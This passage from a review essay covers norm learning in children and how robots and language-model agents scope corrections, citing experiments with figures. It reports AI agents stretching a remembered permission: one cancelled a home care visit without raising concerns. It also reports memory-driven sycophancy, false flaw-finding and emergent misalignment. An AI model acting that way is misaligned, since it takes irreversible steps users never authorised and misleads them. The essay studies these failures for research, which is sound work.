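A third explanation is that children draw sensible conclusions from limited evidence. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that a strange object has a proper use, and that an adult will look confident 80% of the time if it has one and 20% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing a confident adult raises the child's belief in a proper use to 80%, and seeing a puzzled one lowers it to 20%. This fits the finding that children cared whether the adult seemed to know the objects.

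The same reasoning can reproduce what happened with the five puppets. Suppose a demonstration for the child's benefit raises the belief to 90% instead of 80%, and each puppet that does something else cuts the odds to a third. The child's belief as each puppet starts is then:

| | First puppet | Second puppet | Third puppet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult acted by herself | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| Adult showed the child | 90% | 75% | 50% |

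If children object only when they are at least 60% sure, both groups will correct the first puppet, only the taught group will correct the second, and neither will correct the third. A learner could therefore behave like the children without any special response to teaching. I chose these numbers to fit the results, so they aren't evidence that children reason this way.

Hardecker and colleagues (2023) found that preschoolers treat what a unanimous majority does as a norm, but less so after they see someone dissent.

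The rubbish-bag experiment is harder to explain as good reasoning, because the woman clearly had no idea what the junk was for. For that explanation to work, a child would have to start out expecting most deliberate, odd-looking actions to follow a rule. That is close to promiscuous normativity, so the two explanations differ mainly over whether the expectation is reasonable. It may well be reasonable for a three-year-old, who is always coming across new objects that have a right way to be used, such as forks, zips and toothbrushes.

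Young children are less careful than adults about whom a norm applies to. Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children on rules for two invented groups. Seven- and eight-year-olds, like adults, used the proportions of the groups to judge whether a rule applied to one group or both. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to both regardless of the evidence.

Other psychologists think children tend to tie norms to groups. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. But they may have answered this way just because the descriptions divided the creatures into groups. *Is children's norm learning rational?*, a meta-analysis covering 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, compared children's judgements with what the evidence in each experiment made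 most likely. It found that the judgements either matched the evidence or leaned towards applying norms to everyone.

### What the objections might mean

All of this assumes that a child who objects has a norm in mind. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, offer other explanations for why children object in the daxing game. The child may be defending the adult's authority, helping the puppet Max, who seems unable to play, or reacting because Max says "I'm going to dax" and then does something else.

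To separate these, the researchers acted out scenes with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five, nearly all of whom knew the rules for traffic lights. When a figure crossed on red, only 14% of the children said anything, and only one child used normative language. When a figure said it would cross the road but walked across a yard, 41% spoke up, although the figure had broken no traffic rule. The toy format did not keep the children quiet about the red light. When the researchers acted out daxing with miniature figures, 15 of 32 children objected in normative language, roughly the rate in the original study.

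This is a serious problem for the 2008 experiments, in which Max announced one thing and did another. It doesn't explain the later results, because in the experiments without normative language Max said only "Now I have that". But he had slept through the demonstration, so a child who told him "Like this!" may have been explaining what he had missed rather than scolding him. Children who had seen an accidental action rarely did this, which suggests that those who had seen a deliberate one at least thought it was worth passing on.

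*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different objection, that the rules of a game aren't social norms. They define the game, whereas everyday norms vary with the situation and people negotiate them as they go. If so, a child's certainty about daxing is weak evidence of how the same child would learn when it is rude to interrupt. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) likewise warn that earlier studies hadn't fully ruled out other motives for following conventions.

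Some evidence suggests that children connect conformity with approval long before they can object to anything. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds. The infants showed surprise when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else, or accepted someone who behaved differently. They had a whole group to go by, so this doesn't show that they would infer a norm from one action.

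### Beyond German nurseries

The puppet experiments with daxing and junk all took place in Germany, mostly with children from city daycare centres. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, from Pune in India to rural communities in Kenya and Bolivia (*Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, 2022). Some children learned to sort blocks by colour and others by shape. A child then watched another child play, and intervened about three and a half times as often when the player had learned the other rule.

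Children of the Haiǁom, recently settled hunter-gatherers in Namibia, intervened the most and children in Leipzig the least, although the researchers had expected the biggest effect in cities and the smallest among the Haiǁom. Children in the five rural communities mostly used commands such as "Don't do it", while those in the three cities used commands and statements of the rule about equally. In *How preschoolers react to norm violations is associated with culture*, Gampe and Daum (2018) also found a link between children's reactions and cultural values among 80 bicultural three-year-olds.

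Enforcing norms therefore seems common across cultures. But the children in the eight societies had heard "This is how you play this game" and practised the rule first, so the study doesn't show that children everywhere infer norms from a single action.

### What a robot should copy

None of these experiments involved a robot, so applying their results to robot design takes some argument. The first reason to copy the children is speed. A child forms a guess at once and then revises it. A household won't repeat every norm ten times, and a robot that waits for statistical certainty will keep taking Casey's mug in the meantime.

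Children are also selective in ways that a robot could use. They mostly ignore accidents, and a robot that sees someone drop a towel in the hallway likewise shouldn't conclude that towels belong there. Children also pay attention to whether someone seems to know what to do. A resident who reaches straight for the right shelf is much better evidence of where the glasses go than a guest who opens three cupboards before finding one. If someone says "Look" and shows the robot how to load the dishwasher, the robot could give this more weight than something it happened to see, and need more counterexamples before abandoning what it learned.

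A robot would have to recognise these cues first. Language models are still much worse at working out a norm from other people's behaviour than at following one they have been told.

The case against having robots copy children is that children's mistakes have minor consequences. Butler and colleagues point out that a wrong first guess does little harm if the child soon gives it up, while insisting on a norm that doesn't exist can bring anything from a mild rebuke to rejection by other children. When a three-year-old wrongly corrects Max, the puppet carries on and nothing happens to the bark, but a robot that makes the same guess may act on it.

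How sure it should be depends on the costs. Let V be the cost of breaking a norm that does exist, and N the cost of following one that doesn't. If p is the probability that the norm exists, the robot should follow it when

p > N / (N + V)

Suppose the robot sees Blake reach for a mug, stop, and take another one. If no norm applies, the robot loses little by leaving the first mug alone (N = 1), but taking a mug that is off limits would upset someone (V = 10). The robot should leave the mug alone if it thinks the probability of a norm is above 1/11, or about 9%, and one example could be enough to make it that confident.

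Now suppose the robot has seen Casey pour leftover soup down the sink. If the household always does this and the robot doesn't, somebody has to empty the pan (V = 1). If the household doesn't always do this and the robot copies Casey, it may pour away tomorrow's lunch (N = 10). The robot should therefore be more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure before it copies Casey, and one example is far too little evidence for that.

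So it is safer for a robot to infer a norm from a single example, as children do, when the norm is to hold back than when it is to act. This works only in moderation, because a robot that inferred it should leave every object in the kitchen alone couldn't clear anything away. It also shouldn't copy children's habit of correcting others. Few guests would want a robot to tell them they are stacking the plates wrong because it once saw Casey stack them differently.

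A robot that hears "Don't!" has better evidence than the children in the junk study had, because someone has objected. It can be fairly confident that something was wrong, but not necessarily that a lasting norm was involved. It mostly lacks information about how widely a rule applies, and young children are a poor model for judging that because five- and six-year-olds readily apply a rule to everybody.

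The children in the five-puppet experiment also kept seeing others ignore the supposed norm, an advantage the robot may lack. A robot that wrongly concludes from one example that it must stay out of the study will never go in, so nobody will have a reason to tell it that it's allowed in. Nor can it tell whether it's allowed in by watching Casey and Blake walk in and out, because the norm might apply only to robots.

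## Why do robots stretch a correction too far, and what restrains them?

A robot is loading the dishwasher and picks up a wooden chopping board. Casey says, "Don't put that in the dishwasher." This household washes everything wooden by hand, though Casey hasn't said so. The robot overgeneralizes if it applies the correction beyond what Casey meant, for example by washing plastic boards by hand too. It undergeneralizes if it misses something Casey meant to include, for example by putting the wooden salad bowl in the dishwasher the next day.

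A robot can make both errors with a single rule. If it learned "no chopping boards", it will wash the plastic board by hand and ruin the salad bowl. Making the robot more or less cautious won't fix this, because its rule covers the wrong set of objects.

### Measuring both errors

To measure undergeneralization, a tester gives the robot cases inside the scope, such as wooden spoons and bowls, and counts how often it follows the norm, which is its adherence. To measure overgeneralization, the tester gives it cases outside the scope and counts how often it behaves differently from before the correction. The tester compares against earlier behaviour because a robot that has always washed plastic trays by hand didn't learn to do so from Casey's correction.

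Neither number is very informative alone, because a robot can achieve perfect adherence by washing everything by hand and can avoid unwanted changes by ignoring Casey.

Near misses, which resemble the corrected case but fall outside the norm, need a separate error rate. A plastic tray with a wood-grain print is one example. Suppose a test includes 10 near misses and 80 unrelated jobs, such as vacuuming. If the robot changes its behaviour on six near misses and no unrelated jobs, the pooled error rate is 6/90, or about 7%, but the rate for near misses alone is 60%.

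Undergeneralization can also go unnoticed, because a robot that repeats a correction exactly will look right until something moves. *Pack It My Way* (2026) describes a test for this. A resident corrects where a robot has put an object, and the robot stores the new position relative to two other objects. The researchers then rearrange those two objects to see whether the robot preserves the relative position or returns to the old spot.

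### The 2024 experiment

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured both errors in text models. They used 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some contexts, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They wrote half themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest.

The easiest way to use such feedback is to put it in the model's prompt and tell the model to apply it only where relevant. Another way is to train the model on answers that follow the feedback. With existing methods, models that followed feedback better where it applied also changed their behaviour more where it didn't apply.

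The researchers designed C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization) to weaken this link. It turns one sentence of feedback into training data:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might apply. If the feedback is to answer specific Python questions with code only, one category is data structures in various languages.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a queue class in Python. It also writes near misses, such as a question about good C++ libraries for trees.
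3. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.
4. The original model answers all the prompts. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers to the original ones on in-scope prompts, and to keep giving its original answers to everything else.

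The quantity that training minimises has a term for each set of prompts:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near misses)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce a given answer. The two λs determine how strongly the model is held to its old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In the table, higher adherence and lower change outside the scope are better. The overall score is the average of adherence and 1 minus the change outside the scope.

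| Method | Adherence in scope | Change outside scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus examples where nothing should change | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
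| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Preference training on only in-scope prompts is C3PO without the examples of where the correction shouldn't apply. It did much worse than C3PO on both measures, so those examples seem to do more than keep the model from applying the correction too widely.

The overall score weights missed and misapplied corrections equally, which may be wrong for a household norm. On these figures, putting the feedback in the prompt beats C3PO if missing a correction is more than about three times as bad as misapplying one. The column for change outside the scope averages near misses with unrelated prompts, although the researchers report that C3PO greatly reduced the change on both.

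A correction may spread to other tasks partly because a model reuses the same internal machinery for them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow task that made them broadly misaligned. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on the evaluation prompts. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that a model needs examples of what not to change.

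### Do newer models judge scope better?

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten language models a user's stored preferences and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official. Bold headings might suit such a message, but jokes would not. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the preferences that suited the message and 86.5% of those that didn't. In one loan application, a model addressed the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models could recall every preference, so forgetting didn't cause these errors.

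Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply more of the right preferences also apply more of the wrong ones. This pattern is less clear among the better models. Six of the ten models applied between 86% and 89% of the suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. So a model can be much more selective and still follow about as many of the preferences it should.

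When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use only the preferences that suited the task, its misapplication rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its appropriate use of preferences fell by less than four points. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate fell from 41.0% to 21.5%. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, Mistral lost much of its adherence to preferences when asked to think about relevance. The newer models could often tell when a preference didn't fit, but didn't act on this unless told to. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for following preferences and rarely teaches them when to ignore them.

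The test included only cases on which three annotators agreed, so models would probably do worse on finer distinctions. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, where the model must decide whether each remembered fact should be ignored, give limited support or determine the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the nine models tested, but still gave at least one fact too much influence in 53% of its responses and too little in 36%. Each response could involve several facts, so the error rate per fact was lower. Eight of the nine models gave facts too much influence more often than too little.

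Cao and colleagues also found that two common training methods reduced one error but increased the other. Their own method, which scores the two errors separately and traces each to particular words in the response, balanced them better.

### When an agent writes its own rule

An agent with a long-term memory often stores its own summary of what someone said, so it can get the scope wrong either when it writes the summary or when it acts on it. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overgeneralization at these two stages.

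In one experiment, a user asked an agent to delete some benchmark results and added, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, the user asked it to cancel a home care visit because family would be there. The visit included eye drops that the patient's son wasn't trained to give. The agent never cancelled before raising a concern when it didn't have the note, but with the note it cancelled without comment in all ten runs.

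Across 100 simulated everyday situations where the agent should have checked first, such notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to 79%. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from about 1% to 5%. The situations were designed to provoke this failure, so the figures don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

But Fable 5 did not show the same restraint with a different kind of feedback. Some users described being hurt by feedback that had missed their mistakes, and they wanted the agents to catch real errors. After making notes on these conversations, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 60%. Without notes, neither rate was above 4%.

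In Li, Chen and colleagues' *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), file-based memory helped agents choose the right preference, but the agents also applied preferences outside the relevant contexts. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that memory raised agents' average failure rate on a test of excessive agreement from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. It attributes such failures to agents lacking a good way to reject retrieved memories that don't fit.

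An agent can also apply a preference to the wrong people. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes to decide quickly once a workable option appears, though others sharing the decision may not. Similarly, if Casey tells a robot not to bother knocking, the instruction may apply to Casey's room but not to Blake's.

### Robots and misleading resemblances

A robot also has to decide which objects a lesson covers. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A robot that compares appearances may also pack a dish scrubber, and one that compares names may pack a toothbrush. Either robot could leave out the modelling clay, which belongs in the bag but doesn't resemble a paintbrush in appearance or name.

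A designer could make the robot require a closer resemblance before it packs something, but this would exclude more clay as well as more toothbrushes. Amin and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best possible thresholds for the comparison methods, which still made many errors on misleading objects.

GIFT instead uses a language model to infer the purpose of the lesson, such as "pack art supplies", by comparing what the person did with what a robot would have done without information about their wishes. The model then assesses each new object against that purpose. In simulated tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was the most accurate method at predicting which of two movements the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by about 20% on the packing and storage tasks and 7% on two simpler ones. Without the inferred purpose, the same language model missed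 many relevant objects.

In Casey's kitchen, a robot that inferred "protect wood from the dishwasher" would handle both the salad bowl and the wood-grain tray correctly. If it inferred "protect Casey's favourite things", it would make new mistakes, keeping some things out of the dishwasher unnecessarily and putting in others that it should protect. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose a purpose that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT does not measure its own uncertainty.

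### Four restraints

Designers can restrain a correction by stating its scope and exceptions in the rule. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested written rules for robots controlled by language models. Automatically amending the rules to add nuance raised one rule set's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The amendments tended to make the rules more general. Short, general rules rely more on the model's own judgement, and the researchers found that long, detailed rules held up better when the underlying model was compromised.

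A rule's written scope can be too narrow or too broad. "No wooden boards or bowls" leaves the spoons unprotected, while "nothing wooden" covers a bamboo spatula that nobody minds ruining. The model may also apply a rule beyond its written limits. Liang and colleagues found that 93% of the agents' notes were broader than the user's instruction, but even the notes they rated as relatively narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Even complete transcripts of the conversation increased unsafe actions. Designers therefore have to check a rule's wording and test how the agent applies it.

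Contrasting examples, like those in C3PO, show the robot where a correction stops applying, but they can make it apply the correction too narrowly if they are wrong or carry too much weight. If GPT-4 wrongly included the salad bowl among the near misses for Casey's correction, training would teach the robot to keep putting the bowl in the dishwasher. Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint that made the model match its old probabilities for every word on prompts outside the feedback's scope. The model then followed the feedback much less well where it did apply.

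A robot can also start with a narrow rule and widen it after further corrections, but it will break the norm in cases it hasn't met yet, and people will have to repeat themselves. If it starts with a broad rule and accepts exceptions, it will hold back when nobody wants it to. The Yale ownership system does something similar, starting from "never pick anything up" and adding conditions.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* compared FLEX with add-only and remove-only methods, which roughly correspond to these two approaches because the remove-only method started with an exhaustive list of features. Each method scored a perfect 1.00 when the task needed only the kind of edit it could make. When a correction required both kinds, the add-only method scored 0.59 and the remove-only method 0.43, compared with 1.00 for FLEX. A robot therefore needs to be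 able to both add and remove features, whichever approach it starts with.

### Which default is safer?

The severity of the two errors matters here, as it does when a robot infers a norm from a single example, but how long each error lasts matters too. Suppose that after the correction about the chopping board, the robot meets ten new kinds of kitchen item, three of them wooden. It loses 20 points for putting a wooden item in the dishwasher, which ruins it, and 1 point for washing an item by hand unnecessarily.

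A robot that starts narrow puts all ten items in the dishwasher. It ruins three, and Casey corrects it each time, for a total of 60 points. A robot that starts broad washes all ten by hand, seven of them unnecessarily. If Casey makes an exception for each of the seven straight away, the total is 7 points. But Casey may not notice the unnecessary washing at first, and the total will keep rising until Casey does.

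The last column repeats the calculation for a norm about which shelf things go on, where the penalty for fixing a mistake is only 2 points.

| Starting point | Dishwasher (mistake costs 20) | Shelf (mistake costs 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 6 |
| Broad, Casey makes each exception the 1st time | 7 | 7 |
| Broad, Casey makes each exception the 5th time | 35 | 35 |
| Broad, Casey makes each exception the 9th time | 63 | 63 |

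For the shelf, starting narrow does less harm even if Casey notices everything. For the dishwasher, starting broad does less harm unless Casey takes nine or more washes to notice, because by then the needless work outweighs three ruined items. A robot that starts broad should therefore make its caution visible, for instance by leaving the items it isn't sure about beside the sink.

The calculation assumes that people notice a broken norm immediately. They will notice a cracked bowl, but perhaps not that the robot has told a visitor something private. When violations are hard to see or impossible to undo, the robot has more reason to start by applying a correction broadly.

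The discussion so far concerns prohibitions. Stretching a permission makes a robot do more, as when the agent cancelled the care visit, so a robot should interpret "go ahead" narrowly when a mistake would be serious. Liang and colleagues suggest that an agent should store each permission together with its scope, and check with the user before doing something irreversible based on a remembered preference.

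## When should a robot ask what a norm covers?

A robot that isn't sure which situations a correction applies to can ask. But questions take up people's time, so it should ask only when the answer is likely to save more trouble than the question causes.

Suppose Casey has kept the wooden chopping board out of the dishwasher, and the robot considers three possible scopes for the norm: everything wooden (probability 0.5), every chopping board (0.3) and only this board (0.2). The robot loses 10 points if it acts on the wrong scope and 1 point if it asks a question that settles the matter. If it acts on its best guess, it will be wrong half the time and lose 5 points on average, so it should ask. If it were already 95% sure, it would lose only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average by acting, so it should act without asking.

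In general, a question that settles the matter is worth asking when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of the question

where p is the probability of the robot's best guess. With the costs above, the robot should ask whenever p is below 90%. If a mistake cost 100 points, it should ask below 99%. If a mistake cost only 1.5, because Casey could put it right in a moment, even a robot that was 50% sure should act and wait to be corrected.

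A question about a norm is often worth more than this suggests, because the robot can reuse the answer. At 95% certainty, the average loss from acting is 0.5 if Casey notices the first mistake. If the robot would repeat the mistake 20 times before anyone noticed, the average loss is 20 × 0.5 = 10, and the loss from asking one question is small by comparison.

A robot can be very uncertain and still have no reason to ask. If it can't tell whether the rule about wood covers bamboo, and the household owns nothing made of bamboo, the answer won't change what the robot does.

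### Which question to ask

A person who says only "Don't!" about Casey's blue mug could mean any of at least five rules. Suppose a robot uses common sense to assign them these probabilities: leave Casey's things alone (0.35), leave owned things alone (0.35), leave this mug alone (0.15), not now (0.13) and leave blue things alone (0.02). The table shows how much one question helps, again with a penalty of 10 points for acting on the wrong rule and 1 point for asking.

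| Question | Chance of choosing the right rule | Average cost, including the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 6.5 |
| "Does the colour matter?" | 37% | 7.3 |
| "Does it matter whose it is?" | 50% | 6.0 |
| "May I take Casey's white plate?" | 50% | 6.0 |
| "May I take Blake's blue cup?" | 70% | 4.0 |
| "Why not?", if the answer is complete | 100% | 1.0 |

The question about colour is worse than no question, because the answer will almost certainly be no and the robot will learn almost nothing. Asking about Blake's cup is the best of the yes-or-no questions because it separates the two most likely rules. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) similarly describes a good question as one that divides the plausible goals into groups, so that any answer makes the robot less uncertain.

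Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied which kinds of question people ask and like to answer. They distinguish three:

- A label query asks for a verdict on an action: "Can I pour cereal like this?"
- A demonstration query asks the teacher to show the robot what to do from a particular starting point.
- A feature query asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the colour matters or whether the top layer has to be green.

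In the first experiment, 12 people watched videos of simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles, and asked questions before trying the tasks themselves. Each person asked roughly 41 questions, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most of the feature queries tested a specific idea, and only 10% were open questions about what values a feature could take.

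In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda, and Simon asked scripted questions. Thirteen people (72%) thought the feature queries were the smartest. Ten (56%) found label queries the easiest to answer, although the differences in ease were not statistically significant. People took 3.3 seconds on average to answer a label query, 7.2 for a feature query and 24.1 for a demonstration query. But Simon had to act out a whole movement before asking a label query, so label and feature queries both took about 17 seconds in total.

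Simon asked only one kind of question about each skill, so some of these differences may come from the skills rather than the questions. The results also need some adjustment before they apply to norms. "Show me" works poorly for prohibitions because there is usually nothing to see when somebody obeys one. "May I take this?" takes less effort than Simon's label queries because the robot can ask it without moving, and it is safer because the robot hasn't yet taken anything.

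"Why not?" did best in the table, but the first experiment can't show whether people would naturally ask it. Cakmak and Thomaz told participants not to ask about the purpose of the tasks, because they thought purposes would be impossible to explain to a robot. That was reasonable in 2012, but a language model can now make good use of a reason. Still, the answer may be incomplete, and someone who has just said "Don't!" may hear the question as an argument.

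Yes-or-no questions can also miss the conditions on a norm. One participant answered yes to Simon and later wrote that this "would only work for a full box of cereal". If Casey says the robot may take the white plate, the robot should be able to accept a condition, such as "yes, but not when I've got people round".

### KnowNo and the prediction set

Early planners based on language models tended to act even when an instruction was ambiguous. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when such a planner should stop and ask. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

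KnowNo relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a prediction set instead of a single guess. A prediction set is a shortlist that contains the right option with a probability chosen in advance, such as 85%. KnowNo uses it like this:

1. The language model suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability. The robot can't take these at face value, because language models are often confidently wrong.
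3. To find out how far to trust them, the researchers collect 400 example situations and mark the right option in each. They record the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. They set a threshold that the right option reached in at least 341 of the 400 examples, which is just over 85%. (In practice they use a slightly stricter threshold, to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the examples they happened to collect.)
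5. In a new situation, every option that reaches the threshold goes into the set. If there is only one, the robot does it. If there are more, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both go into the set and the robot asks which one. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl goes in, and the robot starts the microwave.

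The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If new situations resemble the examples, the right option will reach the threshold about as often as it did in the examples. The planner fails only when the right option is missing from the set, provided that people answer correctly. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards options D and E, the robot still met its target of 85% correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the model they mainly used.

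In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps, while a similar method without the calibration needed help at 72% of steps to produce equally good plans. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced the help needed by 10–24% across their experiments.

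Even so, the arm asked at least one question in 92% of its trials, which most households would find tiring. KnowNo also counts all mistakes equally, so its threshold is the same for putting a metal bowl in the microwave as for choosing the wrong brand of soda. And it asks what to do now, not what the rule is, so if someone answers "the plastic one" today, the robot may ask again tomorrow.

The need for examples is also a problem at home. Marking 400 of them took between an hour and a half and four hours. If the household then changed its rules, the old examples would not resemble the new situations, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

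### Weighing the answer

More recent methods consider the burden of asking. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference* asks when its uncertainty about a person's goal exceeds a number representing the burden of interrupting them. This rule is simple, but it would have the robot ask whether a norm covers bamboo even in a house with no bamboo.

REVOIR, the system presented in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by estimating how much an answer would improve its actions. It uses a language model to list several things the user might want and rate how well each fits the conversation. For a possible question, it simulates how a user with each of those wants would answer, then estimates how good its next action would be. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

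REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it could see examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

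REVOIR can also take into account that users may correct the agent after it acts. When it did so in a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, it asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method. A robot that reasoned this way would put a cup on the most likely shelf and let Casey move it if needed, but would ask before throwing the cup away.

Strong reasoning doesn't ensure that a model will work out when to ask. When the researchers set GPT-5.4-mini to reason for longer, it asked for very few clarifications, and they found similar trends in other models. They suggest that models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask first. All these results come from users simulated by language models, who don't tire of questions as real people might.

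Another approach is to train the assistant to ask good questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on requests with some information left out. The training process uses the missing information, which the assistant never sees, to judge how much a question helped.

PACT, a system by He, Li and colleagues (2026), lets a household robot decide whether to ask on the basis of what it has learned on previous days. The robot has a limited budget of questions and stores the answers for later. In simulated homes, it helped more accurately than robots that only guessed. He and colleagues also propose a score for such robots:

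clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per task)

A robot that gets 60% of tasks right without asking scores 0.60, while one that asks a question on every task and gets 90% right scores 0.90/2 = 0.45. The score therefore counts each question as an extra task. This may be fair when the robot is fetching a cushion, but a household would surely prefer the second robot for deciding which papers to shred.

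### From conversation to rules

A robot can also ask several questions at the start and write down what it learns. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into a numbered list of preference rules. CLIPR learns preferences, but a household could presumably teach it norms the same way.

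CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and the possible responses to each, but not which response the user would prefer. It uses a language model to find ways the responses differ, such as hot versus cold drinks, and to question the user about any that the conversation hasn't covered. When the model judges that it has enough information, or reaches a limit of about ten questions, it writes the rules.

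It then monitors its decisions. If its accuracy falls unusually far below its average, it considers whether the rules are the cause and may ask another question. It adopts a revised set of rules only if that set does at least as well as the current set on recent decisions that have already been judged.

The table compares CLIPR with three alternatives on simulated household tasks. GATE also asks questions, but works from the conversation transcript without writing rules. CIPHER learns from the user's corrections. The figures show the percentage of choices that matched the user's preferences, averaged over four language models.

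| Task | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER (better version) | No preference information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 83.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 50.3 |
| Tidying objects away | 47.8 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 28.0 |
| Fetching food and drink | 67.1 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 30.8 |

CLIPR also made up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. In a study with 30 people, it chose correctly 84.0% of the time in familiar kinds of situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations, it led GATE by only two percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences.

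That last result deserves caution because rules can look right and still have the wrong scope. In an example conversation from Hyk and Saisubramanian, CLIPR asks how the user likes a drink with a meal, and the user answers, "Cold, always." CLIPR writes, "Always serve drinks cold." The rule leaves out the meal, so a robot following it would serve iced coffee at breakfast time to someone who wanted a hot one at their desk. CLIPR also changes the user's instruction to avoid caffeine after 2 pm to "after lunch". Asking good questions doesn't prevent overgeneralization if the robot then records a broader rule than the user gave. It would help if the robot read each rule back and asked about a case near its edge, such as "So your morning coffee should be cold too?"

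CLIPR asks few questions, but it assumes that the user accepts or rejects every decision, which is a lot of feedback for a household to give. It also assumes that preferences stay the same. If Casey took up hot drinks in the winter, a correct new rule would do badly on decisions from before the change, and CLIPR might reject it.

### When to interrupt

Timing also affects how much a question burdens the person being asked. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that watches through a person's smart glasses and asks about the objects they are handling, including who owns them and whether others may use them. It gives each possible question two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to the current activity and one for later usefulness to the robot, and multiplies them. If the highest product is 0, it asks nothing.

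Eighteen people put away household objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. In one round they chose what to tell the robot, in another the robot asked questions while they worked, and in a third it asked its questions at the end. Overall workload did not differ significantly between rounds. When the robot asked questions, people worried less about what it had not yet learned. When it asked during the task, they had less trouble recalling the circumstances, and 11 of the 18 liked this version best. Others found the interruptions annoying and preferred to answer later.

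If the scores are multiplied, a question unrelated to the current activity always scores 0, however useful the answer would be. The robot might therefore never ask about the locked cabinet, because nobody opens it while wearing the glasses. It could keep a short list of such questions to ask at a quiet moment.

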